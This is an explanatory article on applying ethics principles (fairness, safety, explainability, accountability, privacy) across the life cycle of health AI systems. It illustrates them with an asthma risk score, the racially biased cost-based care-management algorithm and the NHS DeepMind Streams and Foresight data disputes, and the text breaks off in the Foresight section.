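# Ethics principles across the life cycle of health AI systems

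## What the principles ask and how a health AI system is built and run

A health AI system is software that uses a model learned from data to inform or make decisions about a person's health or care. Some systems analyse X-rays or photographs of the retina. Others estimate how likely a patient is to fall seriously ill, raise alarms on hospital wards, help insurers decide what to pay for, or answer patients' questions. A system's developer is the organisation that builds and supplies it, and its deployer is the hospital, insurer or agency that uses it on patients. A large hospital may be both.

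Governments, professional bodies and companies have written many ethical principles for AI. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) cites a worldwide count of more than 200 sets of guidelines for AI in general. The Coalition is a US body of clinicians, software developers, patient advocates and ethicists. Most of the requirements such documents set for health AI fall under five headings: fairness, safety, explainability, accountability and privacy. The principles apply from the first discussion of a system's purpose until the deployer switches it off.

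The life cycle of a health AI system can be divided into six stages: design, data, development, validation, deployment and maintenance, which includes retirement. The US National Academy of Medicine's *Health and Health Care AI Lifecycle* (2025), a chapter of its code of conduct for AI, uses five stages and compares them with the three used by the US General Services Administration and the seven used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. All of these divisions cover much the same work.

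### An asthma risk score from design to retirement

One of the Coalition's worked examples is a risk score for childhood asthma. The software uses a child's electronic health record to estimate the risk of an exacerbation, a serious worsening of symptoms, and clinicians open it from within the record. Suppose a hospital wants such a score so that a nurse can call the families of children at high risk.

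Design starts when a clinician, whom the Coalition for Health AI calls the business owner, makes the case that current practice misses too many children. An executive sponsor from the hospital's leadership checks that the project fits its priorities and budget. The hospital then decides whether to build the score, buy it or develop it with a partner.

The designers must also choose the label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Health records do not list every asthma attack, so the designers might use emergency visits for asthma within twelve months. These visits are a proxy, a measurable substitute for the attacks themselves. A child whose family lives far from a hospital or fears the bill may have a bad attack without an emergency visit. If the hospital buys a finished product, the developer has already chosen the label, and the hospital can only find out what it is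 and decide whether to accept it.

At the data stage, whoever holds the patient records decides whether to release them and on what terms, and the developer decides which to use. Ng, Kapur and colleagues (2022) observe in *The AI life cycle* that developers often use the most convenient data instead of the most suitable. They add that privacy laws and commercial agreements can result in social and clinical details being removed from a dataset before the developer sees it. Without those details, nobody after that point can properly judge whether the data suit the patients.

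The developer then trains the model, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels in past records as closely as possible. Technical staff make most decisions in this development stage. The hospital defines what the score has to achieve, such as fewer emergency visits, and how it will fit into the nurse's working day.

Validation means testing the model on patients it did not learn from. External validation, the more demanding kind, uses patients from other places or periods. The Coalition also recommends a silent evaluation, in which the software scores current patients but no clinician acts on the results. The business owner is responsible for the testing and for staff training, and the hospital decides whether to go ahead with a pilot.

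The nurse first sees the score during the pilot. She is the end user, and she decides whether to call a family. The Coalition wants end users to be able to overrule the software, and wants a record of when they do. If the pilot goes well, the hospital extends the score to all its clinics.

The technology owner, the person responsible for the software's technical side, is mainly responsible for maintenance. The model's performance may change, or drift, as patients, equipment and treatments change. The National Academy of Medicine also notes that a tool can alter the outcomes it predicts. If the nurse's calls prevent attacks, flagged children will have fewer of them, and the score will look less accurate as a result. The hospital must consider these effects when it decides whether to keep the score, send it back for changes or retire it.

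### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

Accounts of how well a system performs commonly use four measures, illustrated here with a made-up validation of the asthma score. Suppose the software scores 1,000 children, of whom 100 have a serious attack within a year.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

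Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The score is therefore wrong about more than half the children it flags, even though its sensitivity and specificity look good. Children who will not have an attack outnumber the others nine to one, so wrongly flagging just 10% of them produces 90 false alarms, compared with 80 correct flags.

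The positive predictive value falls further where the condition is rarer. In a clinic with milder cases, where only 20 children in 1,000 have an attack, the same sensitivity and specificity yield 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, a positive predictive value of 14%. The nurse in that clinic would make about seven calls for every child who needed one.

Staff can change the threshold above which the software flags a child. A lower threshold catches more of the 100 but adds false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack does and how many calls the nurse can make in a week, so choosing it is as much a clinical and managerial decision as a technical one.

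Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the 170 flagged children have an average predicted risk of 47%, about 80 attacks should follow, and 80 did. A score can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for subgroups, which are patients who share a characteristic such as sex, age, race or type of insurance. Suppose 85 of the flagged children have public insurance and 85 have private insurance, with the same average predicted risk. Each group should then have about 40 attacks. If the publicly insured children have 50 and the privately insured children have 30, the score underestimates risk for the first group and overestimates it for the second. A nurse who worked down the list from the highest score would reach some of the publicly insured children later than she should.

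Ng and colleagues complain that researchers often leave out calibration. Published studies more commonly report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would not change it.

### The five principles and their origins

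The international consensus guideline *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness as a tool performing equally well for different individuals and groups, including disadvantaged ones. It acknowledges that perfect fairness may be impossible and asks developers to find biases, report them and make them as small as they can. The Coalition for Health AI also considers who gets access to care and resources as a result of using the tool. An asthma score, for example, might be equally accurate for everyone but help only families who answer the telephone during working hours. There are also several formulas for fairness, and they can conflict.

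Safety means avoiding harm to patients from wrong outputs, misuse of correct outputs, and technical failures, such as a score that stops updating without anyone noticing.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be told why a system gave a particular output. Lekadir and colleagues consider it critical for a tool that makes a diagnosis but unnecessary for one that only outlines an organ on a scan, where a doctor can see whether the outline is correct.

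Accountability requires an identifiable party to answer for the system, correct it and offer redress. Privacy concerns patients' control over information about them, including how easily anyone can trace data back to them. Security is narrower and means keeping intruders out. A hospital with excellent security can still breach privacy by sharing records for a purpose its patients didn't expect.

Most of the principles applied to health AI come from older ones in medical ethics, which commonly uses four: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda, 2026) treats these four as a basic framework for judging AI too. Safety comes from non-maleficence, and fairness from justice. Privacy and explainability come mostly from autonomy, since patients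 cannot make their own decisions without some say over their data and some understanding of the advice they receive. Accountability does not come directly from any of the four. A doctor who gives bad advice can be questioned about it, but a software product may have passed through several companies before it reached the ward, so it is less clear who should answer for its advice.

The World Health Organization held its first meeting on ethics, big data and AI in Miami in 2017, as Goodman, Reis and colleagues (2023) recount in *Global health and big data*. Its member states adopted a strategy on digital health in 2020, and in 2021 WHO published guidance with six principles for AI in health:

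- protecting human autonomy
- promoting well-being, safety and the public interest
- ensuring transparency, explainability and intelligibility
- fostering responsibility and accountability
- ensuring inclusiveness and equity
- promoting AI that is responsive and sustainable

Privacy is not listed separately because WHO includes it under autonomy. The sixth principle also covers matters outside the five headings, such as energy use. In 2024 WHO added guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle text, images and other data together. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound practitioners, reports that this guidance contains more than forty recommendations and a warning about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

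### Four senses of accountability

People who agree that somebody should be accountable often mean different things by "accountable". *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Suppose the asthma score rates a child as low risk, the nurse does not call, and the child ends up in intensive care.

Legal liability determines whether the developer, the hospital or a clinician must compensate the family. Professional accountability means that peers or a licensing body may judge whether the nurse and the doctors met the standards of their profession. Institutional governance is the hospital's work of finding out what went wrong, telling the family and changing or withdrawing the score. Regulatory oversight belongs to public authorities, which can demand evidence from a developer or restrict a product.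 The legal requirements for each vary between countries.

One kind of accountability can work while another fails. Even if the nurse followed the rules and a court finds nobody liable, the score will still miss children like this one until someone at the hospital has the job of fixing it. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for gaps in how organisations assign and carry out such duties, but adds that the law is not wholly absent. Lekadir and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers decide in advance how to divide responsibility for errors, and that they set up compensation and support for patients. They acknowledge that it is still unsettled who should audit these systems and who should be liable for mistakes.

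### One task for each principle at each stage

The tasks below apply the five principles to the asthma score. Most are adapted from recommendations by Lekadir and colleagues and by the Coalition for Health AI.

| Stage | Fairness | Safety | Explainability | Accountability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Check whether the label means the same for every subgroup | List the ways a wrong score could harm a child | Ask nurses and parents what they need to know about a score | Name the business owner, technology owner and executive sponsor | Decide which parts of the record the score can do without |
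| Data | Record age, sex, ethnicity and insurance so that later tests can compare subgroups | Look for missing, impossible or mislabelled entries | Note where the data came from and who labelled them | Put in writing who may use the records and for what | Remove names and other identifiers |
| Development | Try a correction, such as resampling, if errors differ between subgroups | Train on records as untidy as those in daily practice | Build a display of the factors that raised a child's score | Keep a log of model versions and the reasons for changes | Limit what the finished model can reveal about any one child |
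| Validation | Report sensitivity and calibration for each subgroup | Run the score silently on current patients | Test whether explanations make nurses overconfident | Have someone independent of the developer review the results | Attack the system on purpose to see whether records leak |
| Deployment | Repeat the subgroup tests on local patients | Train nurses and let them overrule the score | Hand out a leaflet on the score's purpose and known limits | Tell staff whom to contact about an error | Require a login and record each access |
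| Maintenance | Look for new gaps between subgroups at every audit | Set the level of performance at which the score goes off | Tell users what each update changed | Investigate errors and report back to families | Close access and deal with stored data at retirement |

A mistake in an early row of the table tends to cause problems in later rows. If nobody records insurance status at the data stage, nobody can report calibration for publicly insured children at validation. Ng and colleagues mainly argue that later stages depend on earlier ones in this way. They add that the dependence is circular, because a deployed model influences care, care produces new records, and other developers train the next model on those records.

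The principles can also conflict. Recording a child's ethnicity helps a hospital find bias but also makes it easier for someone to re-identify the child. Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and ask developers to seek consent and ethics approval, then weigh the risk of bias against the risk of re-identification for each project.

### Three ways to turn principles into tasks

The National Academy of Medicine, the Coalition for Health AI and the FUTURE-AI group all aim to make principles usable, but they work at different levels of detail.

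The National Academy of Medicine describes what should have happened by the end of each stage. By the end of design, for instance, a team should have set measurable goals that include clinical and economic outcomes as well as statistical accuracy. Development continues until the system meets those goals and performs equitably across subgroups. The academy treats buying a system as part of development, and it expects the buyer to have the expertise to judge the algorithm, its data needs and its likely biases. Many hospitals do not employ people with this expertise, a shortage that the Coalition calls a pain point. The academy's scheme is short enough to remember, but a team would also need other guidance on what to do day to day.

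The Coalition's guide is closer to a very long checklist. It lists considerations for each of five themes at each of its own six stages. For example, under fairness at the first stage, a hospital that plans to buy a system should find out whether the vendor will share performance figures for each subgroup and let a third party test for bias. The guide also goes furthest in assigning roles. However, the 2024 version was a draft for public comment, and it concentrates on US health care delivery and leaves out products sold directly to consumers.

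Over two years and eight rounds of feedback, 117 experts in 50 countries developed FUTURE-AI, which sets out six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 practices. It puts privacy in a general category and accountability mostly under traceability. Each practice has two grades, one for research prototypes and one for tools meant for patients. Testing a tool on local patients, for example, is "recommended" for prototypes and "highly recommended" for tools meant for patients. FUTURE-AI also breaks every practice into steps with examples. For fairness, the steps include picking the characteristics to compare (such as skin colour for a tool that detects skin cancer), choosing a measure and an acceptable range, and telling users about any bias that remains.

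The Coalition and FUTURE-AI disagree about independent checks. The Coalition regards outside evaluation as crucial in high-risk settings, because a developer has a commercial interest in good results and may overlook its own mistakes. Its life cycle includes review points before and after a system goes into use. The FUTURE-AI experts considered recommending that third parties conduct clinical evaluations, but dropped the idea as impractical at scale, especially where resources are short. A rule that only wealthy hospitals can follow would keep useful tools from poorer ones, but poorer hospitals are also the least able to detect a developer's errors themselves.

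### Are the principles too vague?

The most common criticism of ethical principles for AI is that they do not specify what to do. A developer can agree that the asthma score should be fair and still not know which subgroups to compare or how large a difference is tolerable. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of WHO's principles and of similar documents from the European Commission and UNESCO. It argues that they address a broad audience and remain too abstract for the people who build and run the systems. One of the paper's writers works at WHO, which gives the criticism some weight.

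Lekadir and colleagues deliberately left out specific techniques, and during their consultation they discarded proposals that prescribed particular methods. They argue that the right method depends on the use and that many tasks have no settled standard yet. For example, a tool that reads mammograms has to handle differences in breast density, which are irrelevant to an asthma score. Nearly every principle therefore begins with a practice in which the team defines its own sources of bias, clinical settings or need for explanation.

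This answers part of the objection by explaining why a guideline cannot name the subgroups or the statistical method for every product in advance. It helps less with deciding how much is enough. A team that follows the procedure will know and have documented that its score misses more attacks among publicly insured children, but the guideline will not settle whether the hospital may use the score anyway. Somebody has to make that judgement, so naming the responsible people matters more than it may seem to in a table of thirty tasks. Lekadir and colleagues also accept that their recommendations may be expensive enough to put small developers and poorer health systems at a disadvantage, though they expect early adopters to save on later repairs.

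To see whether researchers apply the principles, Ihaddouchen and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2023 and found 673 papers on hospital AI that touched on at least one WHO principle. Most were reviews or opinion pieces. The team checked whether each paper discussed a principle in depth or only mentioned it, then looked separately at the 44 papers that developed a particular system.

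| WHO principle | All 673 papers, in depth | 44 development papers, in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0% |

Accountability drops the most, from 29% of all papers to 7% (three) of the 44 that built something. Explainability largely keeps its share, perhaps because developers can treat it as an engineering problem. Ihaddouchen and colleagues highlight one team whose model for predicting death in intensive care displayed how each factor's importance changed over time. The WHO guidance made little visible difference, as papers discussed an average of two principles in depth both before and after 2021. These shares probably overstate how often the field addresses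 the principles, because the search excluded every paper that mentioned none.

The same review graded the 44 development papers on a nine-level readiness scale, from a first idea to full use in clinics. Thirty-one described work that had not yet reached validation. Twelve were validating a model, and one tested a model in real time without making it part of care. Most of those later-stage papers still concentrated on a single principle. No paper came from the top three levels, where a system is in use on patients, so the review contains no evidence on deployment and maintenance. This gap does not prove neglect, because hospitals may well check deployed tools for bias or error without writing an academic paper about it.

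Other reviews have similar findings and limits. Wubineh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 33 articles that found little use of ethics frameworks in practice and little reporting of how they were applied. Their own review covers 22 empirical studies, most of which gathered opinions through interviews, focus groups or workshops. Such studies record what clinicians and patients worry about, but do not measure whether applying a principle in a hospital changes what happens to patients.

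## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

A poor choice of label at the design stage can make a system unfair even if its predictions are accurate. The best-known case is a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost, but health systems treated it as a measure of how ill each patient would be.

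### How health systems used the score

Health systems often have care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more attention from nurses, extra appointments with a primary care doctor and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to invite. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these tools and cites industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

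The score draws on a patient's age, sex, type of insurance and insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not on race. The health system in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It sent primary care doctors background information on their patients above the 55th percentile and asked whether the programme would help those patients. The health system ran the software three times a year, Obermeyer said in a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*.

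The developer had reasons to choose future cost as the label. Insurance claims record costs in detail, whereas no single number measures health. The programmes also aim partly to save money, and the health system bore some of the financial risk of its patients' care under its contracts with insurers. Cost was also the industry's usual measure, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

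### Black and White patients with equal scores

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores and health records for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as White, all of whom had insurance. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data cover about 100,000 patient-years.

The problem was not visible in the average scores, which were similar for Black patients (52nd percentile) and White patients (50th percentile). But Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2, or 58% more. Their care cost only 12% more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540.

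The team found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions on average (4.8 versus 3.8). They also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol at equal scores. Using earlier research, the team calculated that the difference in blood sugar control alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

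Costs at equal scores were nearly the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the following year and White patients $34,059. If R is the score, C the cost, H the number of chronic conditions and E an average, then:

- E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]
- E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

The score was therefore well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health, because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including lack of transport, difficulty getting away from work or children, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

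To estimate how many Black patients the score passed over, the team ran a simulation. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The top 3% of this sample is about 3,000 patient-years, so the number belonging to Black patients would rise from roughly 530 to 1,400. A real score probably could not achieve this, because the simulation used patients' recorded health in the year that the score was supposed to predict.

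### An accurate prediction and an unfair ranking

To see how the bias arises, suppose a programme has two places and three candidates. Patients A and B have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. A lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave. B works shifts, has no car and sees a doctor much less often. Patient C has three conditions and sees a doctor regularly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Rank by cost | Rank by conditions |
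|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| B | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 3 | Joint 1 |
| C | 3 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 | 3 |

The places go to A and C. B is sicker than C but misses out because B gets less care and therefore costs less. Every cost prediction is exactly right, so the developer cannot fix this by making the predictions more accurate, and a validation that compares predicted with actual costs would not reveal the problem. If the label were the number of chronic conditions instead, A and B would get the places.

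### Why leaving out race did not prevent the bias

B ranks last because the model predicts cost and B will cost less. If Black patients are more often in B's position, the score will rank them too low even though the table has no column for race.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, object to removing sensitive inputs, a practice known as fairness through unawareness. They argue that most of the remaining data carry traces of the same discrimination, so a developer must either discard nearly everything or keep biased data. In the care-management score, past visits, procedures and costs all depend partly on access to care. Removing race from a formula also does not correct a biased label. Some older clinical formulas explicitly adjust for race, but a growing number of medical specialties are abandoning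 this practice, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

Leaving out other inputs may help more. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is a proxy, adding an input can make predictions of the real outcome worse. For models that are linear in the input, this happens if, among patients who are otherwise alike, the input rises with the proxy but falls as the real outcome rises, or is unrelated to it. Past spending might be such an input. Among patients with the same diagnoses, those who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but they may not be sicker.

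They tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the hospital's records. Both of their models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping past costs, because the smaller model also dropped race, age and sex.

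### Results with other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. None of the models used race, and they differed only in their labels, which were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model, the table shows their share of all costs and illness and the percentage who were Black.

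| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost lowered the top group's share of costs by 4.4 percentage points, raised its share of illness by 4.3 points, and nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. Predicting avoidable cost may be the best compromise for a programme that has to save money, since care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital.

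### The developer's response

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3.7 million people with commercial insurance, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

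The study does not name the product, but New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division, as GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reported in 2019. In a letter that October, the state's health commissioner and superintendent of financial services told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results "unlawful in New York", whether intentional or not, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

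UnitedHealth responded publicly that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but Obermeyer and colleagues write that the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and health systems used it for that. Agyei cites the score as one example of unclear responsibility for clinical AI. In this case, the developer could defend its cost model as accurate, while the hospitals that used it had not chosen cost as the label to predict.

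In a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, the company also said that the score was "just one of many data elements". Doctors did make their own judgements, but the study found that these did little to correct the bias caused by the label. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the health system had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

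### Criticism and limits of the study

The main data come from one hospital, though the developer's national replication makes it unlikely that the finding was peculiar to that place.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, warn against judging an algorithm's fairness by how many people it selects from each group. In their example of lung cancer screening, 74% of Black people and 62% of White people in one dataset had a risk above the recommended threshold of 2%. Lowering the Black screening rate to match the White rate would deny scans to people likely to benefit from them. Coots and colleagues nonetheless accept that the care-management score was biased, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. By the same reasoning, the best evidence for the chronic-conditions label is that using it identified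 more illness, which in turn raised the share of Black patients selected.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too. A condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may appear healthier than they are. If this affected Black patients more, the study understated the gap. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but results exist only for patients who were tested.

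The study also did not measure whether a different label would make patients healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems are assuming the sickest patients will benefit most from a nurse's help. Some very sick patients may already be getting all the care that could help them. Trials could answer these questions, but they are rare. HCN's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare* summarises a systematic review of 63 studies on how health algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities. Fifty-one were modelling studies and one was a randomised trial.

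### Whether such scores have changed

In 2019 the researchers and the developer planned to keep working together, without pay, and to use a better label in a future version. It is unclear whether Optum changed the label in the product it sells, or how the New York inquiry ended. NIHCM, a health care foundation that paid for the study, notes in *Research Insights* that the researchers also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms.

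At least one competitor, Milliman, tested its MARA risk scores for racial bias in 2020, using measures similar to the study's. MARA does not use past costs as an input, because Milliman did not want a patient's score to rise when poor care led to unnecessary treatment. But Obermeyer said in the 2023 interview that many of the algorithms health systems used to find high-risk patients had the same large bias.

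### Questions to answer before choosing a label

The questions below draw on work by Obermeyer, Coots, Zanger-Tishler and their colleagues. A design team could have answered most of these questions for the care-management score with data a hospital already had.

| Question | Answer for the care-management score |
|---|---|
| What is the programme meant to achieve? | Mainly to prevent crises that lead to emergency and hospital care |
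| What has to happen before the label appears in the records? | The patient has to get care, and someone has to bill for it |
| Do equally ill subgroups have the same average label? | No, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year |
| Would another reasonable label select different people? | Yes, the share of Black patients ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% |
| Do any inputs predict the proxy better than the real outcome? | Past costs probably do |
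| Can the team measure the real outcome more directly? | In part, with blood tests and blood pressure readings |

Coots and colleagues apply the second question to diabetes. A survey can ask people whether a doctor has ever told them they have the disease, and it can also test their blood. A model trained only on the survey answers will underestimate risk in groups that seldom see a doctor. Blood tests cost more, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that a team collect the better measure for a small sample. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, the team can use it to compare labels and inputs.

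Kusner and Loftus would also ask whether to use an algorithm at all. They see it as a warning sign when ethnicity affects nearly all the available information, because a prediction may then hide a problem that needs a different remedy. For patient B, evening appointments or a lift to the clinic might help more than a better score.

### Who should take part

Nobody on a typical design team knows everything needed to answer these questions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that, in this case, data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access affects costs, ethics and compliance staff may not have known how to test a score for subgroup differences, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could result from too little treatment. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* (2025) argues for including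 people who understand public health and community engagement.

Patients can explain why the records look as they do. Someone in B's position could tell the team that the clinic closes before her shift ends, while claims would show only a lack of visits. Kusner and Loftus want developers to work with the people their algorithms are likely to affect. In KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock similarly argues that communities should help govern the tools meant to serve them. These arguments draw on experience and principle and do not establish how often involving patients leads to a better label. In the care-management case, researchers found the bias by comparing costs with health records. A team that only met with patients might have suspected the problem without learning its size.

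Hospitals that buy a finished score can still ask what label it was trained to predict. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) gives health-system leaders an equity checklist to use before buying and sample clauses for contracts with developers. A hospital could, for instance, require the developer to disclose the label and to report, for each subgroup, how ill patients are at a given score.

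## NHS patient records used to develop AI

Once a design team has chosen a label, the developer needs real patients' records to train and test the model. Patients gave their doctors that information to get treatment, so somebody has to decide whether a company or university may use it for another purpose. *Ethics of AI in healthcare* (Gorelik, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 107 of 227 papers on the subject raised privacy, but only 37 raised informed consent.

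Two projects in England's National Health Service (NHS) led to disputes about what patients had agreed to. In 2015 a London hospital trust sent about 1.6 million patients' records to the AI company DeepMind to develop an app. Researchers later trained a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people.

### Consent and other legal grounds

Anyone who uses NHS records in England has to satisfy two sets of rules. The first is the duty of confidentiality. A doctor may share identifiable information if the patient consents, and consent is implied for direct care. When a GP refers someone to a heart specialist, both assume the specialist will see the notes. Implied consent does not cover research or product development. These require explicit consent or another legal route, such as section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which permits sharing without consent in specific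 circumstances. The health secretary can also direct NHS England, the body that runs the service, to collect data for a stated purpose.

The second set of rules is data protection law, which requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data and a further condition for health data. Consent is one possible basis, but public bodies more often rely on the need to carry out their official tasks, and researchers more often rely on a condition for research in the public interest. A project can therefore comply with data protection law without asking patients for consent and still breach confidentiality.

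The NHS also has the Caldicott principles, which a government-commissioned committee drew up in 1997. Under these principles, staff should justify each purpose for using patient information and use the minimum identifiable information necessary.

### The Royal Free hospitals and Streams

Streams was an app to help clinicians identify and treat acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It applied a fixed NHS formula to blood tests, so it was not strictly a health AI system. However, DeepMind and its parent company, Google, also had a contractual right to use the records for wider purposes, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). In November 2015 an ethics committee approved a separate DeepMind project to predict kidney injury with machine learning, but DeepMind did not pursue it.

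The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust transferred the records in October 2015 and ran a live feed until September 2017. They covered people who had attended its hospitals or had blood tests processed in its laboratories over the previous five years. The messages recorded admissions, discharges, test orders and results, and some included free-text notes. The trust did not ask patients for consent or tell them about the transfer, and it did not use section 251.

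DeepMind designed the app with synthetic data and used patients' records to test its safety. Google gave evidence that these tests involved only 200 to 300 patients. The claimant's lawyers argued that the figure was 1.6 million, relying on a letter from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The court did not need to settle the point. If Google's figure is right, DeepMind held more than 5,000 records for every one it used in the tests.

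In July 2017 the ICO concluded that the processing did not fully comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 and that testing the app was not direct care. DeepMind publicly accepted that it had got this wrong. The trust gave the ICO an undertaking about its future use of data. But in 2018 a law firm that audited Streams for the trust concluded that testing could count as direct care and that the trust had not breached confidentiality. The National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, disagreed with the firm.

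Clinicians at the trust began using the Streams app in February 2017. The trust stopped using it for kidney injury in about November 2019 and had stopped using it altogether by January 2023.

### Why the patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had transferred. He first brought a data protection claim, but dropped it after the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case brought against Google that each person would have to prove financial loss or distress. He then sued for misuse of private information, seeking damages only for loss of control over it.

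In England, one person can bring a claim on behalf of a whole class only if all its members have the same interest in the claim. The lawyers therefore had to leave out anything that made some patients' cases stronger, such as a sensitive diagnosis or severe distress. This left the weakest claim that any member might have, such as that of a hypothetical patient who made one brief hospital visit, suffered no upset and had already made the visit public. The High Court decided in May 2023 that such a person had no realistic prospect of winning, so the whole claim failed.

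The Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 11 December 2024. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) quotes the court's conclusion that such a class claim is "always going to be very difficult to bring". Barristers writing in 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) thought the ruling probably ended representative claims of this kind.

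The courts did not decide that the transfer was lawful. Both sides accepted that individual patients might have valid claims if they were still within the time limit. But a patient with a modest claim has little reason to pay for a lawsuit against Google. Of the four senses of accountability described earlier, regulatory oversight led to a finding and an undertaking, but legal liability led to no compensation for the class.

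### Foresight and records collected for COVID-19

Foresight learns from medical histories much as a chatbot learns from text. The developers turn each diagnosis, admission, procedure or vaccination into a code, and the model learns to predict the next code in a patient's history. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a dataset of more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dated from November 2018 to December 2023. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model inside an NHS England computer system. They hoped it would eventually help clinicians and planners predict illness and act earlier.

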